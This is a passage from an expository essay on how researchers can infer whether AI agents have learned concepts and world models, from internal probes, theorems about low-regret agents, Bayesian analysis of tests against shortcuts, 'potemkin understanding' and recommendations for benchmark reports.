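Internal evidence is most useful when several explanations fit an agent's behaviour. It can show that an agent has computed something it fails to use, as with the taxi-route network that encoded its location but later stopped tracking it accurately. It can also show that the agent's choices depend on a plan, which a high score can't show.

But both probes and interventions require access to activations, and the companies behind the strongest models don't give it to outsiders. The developers can use these methods themselves. For example, Kumar and colleagues cite a study of Claude which found that the model added 36 and 59 partly by a rough rule about numbers near 40 and 50. Other researchers can study the models that solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 only through the models' moves and any reasoning or notes they write down.

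Researchers with access to a model's internals would still need a concept to probe for and many labelled examples of it. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 games of Sokoban, whereas a rule in an unfamiliar game may matter for only a few dozen moves. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the programs behind 20 public ARC-AGI-3 games to label 69 recurring mechanics, then uses the labels to measure how quickly a small world model learns to predict each one. Researchers could use the same labels to train probes on an open model while it plays, though only OpenAI could do this with GPT-6.2 Astra. They could then change what the model represents about a click and see whether it clicks somewhere else.

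## What success across many tests implies

Researchers without access to a model's activations have to infer what it has learned from its behavior. Two theorems from Google DeepMind researchers give the best reason to think that behavior can be enough evidence. They apply to any agent that does well in a wide enough range of situations, whatever its architecture or training.

### Working out causes from an agent's choices

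*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a decision and receives a utility, a number for how good the outcome is. The environment is a set of variables joined by a causal graph. Local interventions then change the environment by setting a variable to a fixed value or transforming it without regard to the other variables (such as moving an object two squares to the left). The agent knows what has changed but can't practise in the changed environment. As before, the agent's regret, $\delta$, is how far it falls short of the best policy, here in expected utility.

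If the agent decides optimally under all local interventions and random mixtures of them, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the utility. If its regret is at most $\delta$, its decisions determine an approximate causal model, whose error grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small.

The barometer and the storm can show how decisions reveal causes. Suppose an agent in a weather simulator bets on "storm" or "no storm" without seeing the weather. Storms normally occur on 20% of days, and we want to find out what the agent has learned about $p$, the probability of a storm when someone forces the needle to "low". We tell it that we will force a storm with probability $q$ and otherwise force the needle. The best bet changes when

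$$q + (1-q)\,p = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the agent switches to "storm" at $q = 0.375$, then $p = 0.2$. This is the normal rate of storms, so the agent is betting as if the needle has no effect. An agent that had learned only that low readings go with storms might bet on "storm" even at $q = 0$, and it would lose four times out of five.

The proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which excludes most games, although Richens and Everitt expect the result can be extended. The result also has rare exceptions, such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies but not its average. They illustrate the result with a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without experimenting, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

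### Working out probabilities from choices between goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose actions do change the environment. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent has at least two actions, sees the whole state, and can get from any state to any other. Each goal the agent receives is a sequence of one or more steps, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The paper also assumes that, for every goal of depth $n$ or less, the agent's probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible.

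Let $P$ be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The agent's policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ for every such transition, and for $n > 1$ the error satisfies

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

To see how this works, imagine a door with two states, closed and open. Pushing the closed door opens it with probability $p$, and pulling the open door always closes it. The other two combinations do nothing. We give the agent a goal that involves pushing the closed door ten times and closing it again after each success. The agent can achieve this goal in either of two ways:

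- start with a pull, and have the door open on at most $r$ of the ten pushes
- start with a push, and have the door open on more than $r$ of them

The first action doesn't count towards the ten, so it only reveals which alternative the agent has chosen. If $p = 0.7$, the chances are as follows.

| $r$ | At most $r$ openings | More than $r$ openings | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Push |
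| 6 | 35% | 65% | Push |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Pull |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Pull |

An optimal agent switches at $r = 7$, so $p$ must be between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes instead of ten, it would switch at 70, and we could place $p$ between 0.694 and 0.704. We learn this from the agent's first actions, without seeing whether the door opens.

We can estimate $p$ less precisely from a less capable agent's choices. If the agent's success rate can be as low as 60% of the best possible, it may still choose "more than 7", because 38% is just above 60% of 62%. It would then switch at 8, leading us to overestimate $p$. Longer goals can make up for this. For $P = 0.7$ and a depth of 101, the error bound is 0.065 for an optimal agent and 0.20 for one with $\delta = 0.9$. Increasing the depth to 1,001 lowers the second agent's bound to 0.065.

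Rare events are an exception. If $P = 0.01$, the bound for an optimal agent at depth 101 is 0.014, which is larger than $P$, so the agent might not even have learned that the event can happen.

The theorem doesn't hold for agents that optimise only the next step. If the goal is for the door to be open immediately after the first action, pushing is the best action whether $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99, so we can't infer anything about $p$ from the agent's policy. If the agent could also kick the door, a preference for pushing would show that pushing works at least as often as kicking, but the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.02 and 0.01. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can put a useful bound on a transition probability from such an agent's policy. The ten-push goal avoids this problem because it compares $p$ with a number we choose.

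*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or choose partly at random. The version for random choices requires $\delta$ to be below one half. An agent can't toss a coin instead of learning about the door, because it would too often pick the worse alternative when the two differ greatly.

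Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. But the recovered probabilities were close to the true ones on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. At least in a small environment, researchers can recover a good model from an agent's choices even if the agent fails at some goals.

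The transition probabilities also determine affordances as Khetarpal and colleagues define them, because the probabilities show how closely each action's actual outcomes match the intended ones. An agent may not need a complete world model, and *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) studies how affordances allow a language model to serve as a partial one.

But these probabilities don't determine every causal relation. Suppose that flipping a switch turns on a lamp and an alarm in the same step. An agent that has learned this can plan for any goal involving them without knowing whether the lamp sets off the alarm or the reverse. It would need to know only if the environment changed, for example if someone covered the lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. A benchmark that varies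 only the goal therefore can't show that an agent has learned causal relations of this kind.

### From a theorem to a benchmark

Both theorems assume an agent with low regret, and a finite benchmark can't establish this for all the cases the proofs require. The causal theorem requires the most cases. If an environment has ten variables with two values each, an intervention can leave each variable alone, reverse it, or set it to either value. There are $4^{10}$ such combinations, or about a million, not counting random mixtures of them.

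If an agent passes 100 levels picked at random, we can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than 3% of such levels, because $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. This bound applies only to the kinds of levels that were sampled. The CoinRun agents that completed nearly every new level still ran past the coin when researchers moved it. Even among levels of the sampled kind, an agent could fail every time on just under 3% of them, whereas the second theorem limits its failure rate on every goal.

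The second theorem needs far fewer cases, since the proof uses only a small set of goals like the one about the door. But an agent could achieve those goals with a stored list: push first if $r$ is 6 or less, otherwise pull. The list determines $p$ just as well as a detailed simulation of the door would, but an agent couldn't use it to decide whether to try the door or take another route. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is about what a policy encodes, not how the agent uses that information or what the agent knows. To rule out a stored list, a test would need more kinds of goals than an agent could store answers for.

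Still, the theorems give some support to weaker conclusions. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that adapts to a smaller set of changes has learned part of the causal model. If a robot adapts well when researchers vary friction and mass, and no single fixed behavior works for all of those changes, it has probably learned something about friction and mass. This is less likely the better a shortcut would have done on the same tests.

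### How far a result should change our minds

Suppose we think it equally likely that an agent has learned a concept, $C$, or one particular shortcut, $K$. If it passes a test, the probability that it has the concept becomes

$$P(C \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid C)}{P(\text{pass} \mid C) + P(\text{pass} \mid K)}$$

The numbers in the next table are invented for illustration. The poor harness, perhaps one that deletes the agent's reasoning after every move, cuts both pass rates to a third.

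| Test | Passes with concept | Passes with shortcut | Belief in concept after a pass | Belief in concept after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut usually works | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Shortcut rarely works, good harness | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Shortcut rarely works, poor harness | 30% | 3.3% | 90% | 42% |

Passing the first test barely changes the initial 50% probability that the agent has the concept, while passing the second raises it to 90%. A pass is equally informative with either harness, because the poor harness reduces the chance of passing by the same factor whether or not the agent has the concept. With the good harness, a failure is strong evidence that the agent lacks the concept. With the poor one, most agents that have the concept also fail, so a failure lowers the probability only from 50% to 42%.

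This is why *Agentic Large Language Models* warns against drawing conclusions from a single success or failure. A child may fail a test about other people's false beliefs, for example, because the wording of the question confuses her. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers readily question a model's successes but seldom its failures. In one experiment they describe, people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, but only the people had received instructions and training. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

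Passing many tests is much stronger evidence if each test would make a shortcut fail in a different way. Two independent passes on the second test would raise belief to nearly 99%. But if a shortcut that passes once always passes again, as "run right" does on every ordinary CoinRun level, the second pass adds no evidence. Passing on ten new layouts may therefore be weaker evidence than passing on one new layout, one colour swap and one new goal.

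The calculation also assumes that there are only two possibilities. Suppose we instead give 40% to the concept, 40% to the known shortcut and 20% to some rule that nobody has thought of, and that this rule also passes 90% of the time. After a pass on the second test, belief in the concept is only

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 62\%$$

More tests of the same kind would rule out the known shortcut but not the unknown rule. The agents that followed a single colour channel show that this is a realistic concern. The 20% is a guess, and it is hard to know how large the figure should be for machines.

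### Tests made for people

A few questions are often enough to tell whether a person understands a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that this is because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will give a wrong definition and also write haiku with the wrong syllable count. So a teacher can take a correct definition as a sign that the student could write a haiku.

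They represent an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels each relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $F_h$ the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ such that

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \ \Rightarrow\ f = f^*$$

The guarantee depends on $f$ being in $F_h$. A machine with an interpretation that no person would have might answer every question in $S$ correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. Many confused machines may pass an exam that few confused people pass, so the same mark would be weaker evidence that a machine understands the concept.

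To look for cases of this, the researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could also classify examples, write an example that met extra conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

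The published "potemkin rates" are 0.40 for writing, 0.40 for editing and 0.55 for classification. The first two are the shares of tasks the models failed. For classification, the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers so that guessing, which is right half of the time, would score 1. The models therefore misclassified about 28% of examples. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

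In another test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged its own work. The judgment conflicted with the original answer in about 11% of cases on average, ranging from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. Some models therefore applied the same concept differently from one question to the next, so their errors didn't all come from a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept.

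The lack of a human comparison is a serious weakness. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. The post's author guesses that people would do better than the models, but only a test could show by how much. The post also objects that doubling the rates makes them look worse than they are. This is reasonable for classification, but the post also halves the writing and editing rates, which the researchers don't describe as doubled.

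The writing tasks also measure more than the concept. A model might have to write an example of a literary technique that is about friendship, uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity". In psychology, it had to illustrate two biases while avoiding a third. A model could fail because of any of these conditions, and the researchers didn't test them separately.

Mancoridis and colleagues accept that defining a concept correctly may be too weak a test of understanding it. In a further analysis, they also required correct answers to several classification questions, and found only modest improvement. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. As with puzzles that have ten test inputs, this makes occasional slips look like a lack of understanding.

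They also developed an automatic test, in which a model writes new questions about a concept, answers them and grades its answers. In their published example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer. They count this as a misunderstanding because a grader who understood the concept would have accepted the answer. The rejection could also be a mistake in counting generations. Asking the same question several times would help distinguish the two explanations.

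The models in the study are old, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models. The argument about keystones doesn't depend on those rates, and it applies equally to ConceptARC, where a puzzle that excludes every rule a person would think of may still allow one based on the order of the digits. The argument doesn't settle whether a machine must make human mistakes to have a concept.

### Three standards for having a concept

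Even if an agent opened the right door in every level tested, people who agreed on all the results could still disagree about whether it has the concept of a key, because they have different standards for having a concept.

One standard for having learned a concept is broad and reliable transfer. The best argument for it is that a concept is useful because it works in new situations, and an agent that can use its knowledge wherever it applies seems to lack nothing important. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that adds by a general procedure no person uses. They would call this model competent at addition, but they wouldn't say the same of one that looks up sums in a giant table, because the table has no answer for a sum it doesn't contain. The theorems also show that an agent can't transfer widely enough without encoding how its environment works. It is hard to say how wide is enough,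 though, because a large enough table can cover any finite test.

Another standard requires the agent to have the right internal mechanism. The best argument for this standard is that the mechanism determines what the agent will do in situations nobody has tested. Two systems may add numbers up to 1,000 equally well but perform very differently when the base changes. A mechanism can also be present when performance is poor. Millière and Rathkopf describe networks that had already learned a general procedure for modular addition (adding as on a clock face) but did badly on new sums until they lost the memorised answers that interfered with it.

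Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that findings about the internal workings of language models, combined with a theory of understanding, make it increasingly hard to maintain that the models merely imitate patterns of language. They also point out that the models, unlike people, use several mechanisms in parallel. This makes the standard hard to apply, because an agent may have a general rule for keys alongside three shortcuts. Researchers also have to avoid treating the human mechanism as the only right one, a mistake that Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism".

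The third standard is that the agent makes human-like errors. If it does, we can learn a lot about it from a short exam designed for people, and its users can anticipate its mistakes. Researchers can test for this by comparing more than total scores. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes comparing models with people on accuracy, reaction times and patterns of errors as matrix puzzles become more complex.

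But human errors can be a sign that a concept is missing. GX-Chen and colleagues found that language models shared adults' bias towards OR rules, which made the models worse at finding causes. It would also be odd to deny that an agent has a concept just because it makes no errors to compare with people's. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related double standard, "anthropofabulation", in which researchers expect near-perfect performance from machines while excusing people's mistakes.

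Human-like errors are a good reason to trust an agent's results on a test made for people, but an agent could have a concept without making them. Transfer to new tasks is a better requirement for having a concept because it doesn't exclude agents that are unlike people. An agent's internal mechanism is evidence of how far that transfer will extend.

### What a benchmark report should contain

Whichever standard researchers adopt, they have to explain how a score supports their claim. Psychologists say a test has construct validity when it supports claims about what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 experts to review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the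 benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately well. The review also ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference. Its recommendations are still useful here. Adapted to claims about concepts, they suggest that a report should include:

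- **The claim.** "Uses keys of new colours to reach new goals" is specific enough to be wrong, while "understands affordances" is not. If the concept has parts, each part needs its own score.
- **Scores without the concept.** These include a random agent, a program for each known shortcut and, for multiple-choice questions, a model that sees only the answers.
- **Scores for the other skills involved.** An agent that can't read the image or control the gripper may fail without lacking the concept.
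- **The choice of levels.** The report should explain how the designers picked them and give separate results for those on which the concept and a shortcut lead to different actions.
- **Earlier exposure.** This covers similar puzzles as well as exact copies, along with any older benchmark that supplied the material.
- **The conditions.** Readers need to know the harness, the number of attempts and runs, the uncertainty, and whether people had the same instructions and practice.
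- **An analysis of errors.** Bean and colleagues recommend checking whether failures come from the intended difficulty or from something else. Successes need the same check.

Mondorf and colleagues' results for ConceptARC show why separate scores matter. These are the percentages of test inputs solved for four of the concepts:

| Concept | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma4-31B | GPT-OSS-120B | VARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
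| Filled and not filled | 71.1 | 60.5 | 48.2 | 16.9 |
| Horizontal and vertical | 73.2 | 64.2 | 47.8 | 9.3 |
| Inside and outside | 58.0 | 61.3 | 33.8 | 38.5 |
| Same and different | 36.3 | 44.1 | 17.7 | 12.6 |

Qwen3.5-27B has the highest score overall, but Gemma4-31B did better on two of these four concepts. VARC, the small network trained on three examples per puzzle, beat GPT-OSS-120B on "inside and outside" but scored far below it on "horizontal and vertical". A single average would hide both results. Mondorf and colleagues report that scores varied by only one or two points between runs, so repeating the runs probably would not reverse these differences.

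Scores on smaller benchmarks should be interpreted with more caution. On 100 independent tasks, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so an agent that scores 75% may be just as good. If only ten of those tasks can distinguish an agent that has learned the concept from one that uses a shortcut, the margin of error on those ten is much wider.

Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They judge it generally valid for measuring performance on school maths, but want more explanation from anyone who uses it to make claims about "logical reasoning". They would also like to know how much of the difficulty comes from reading the problems, and recommend keeping some problems private because models did markedly worse on new questions of the same kind.
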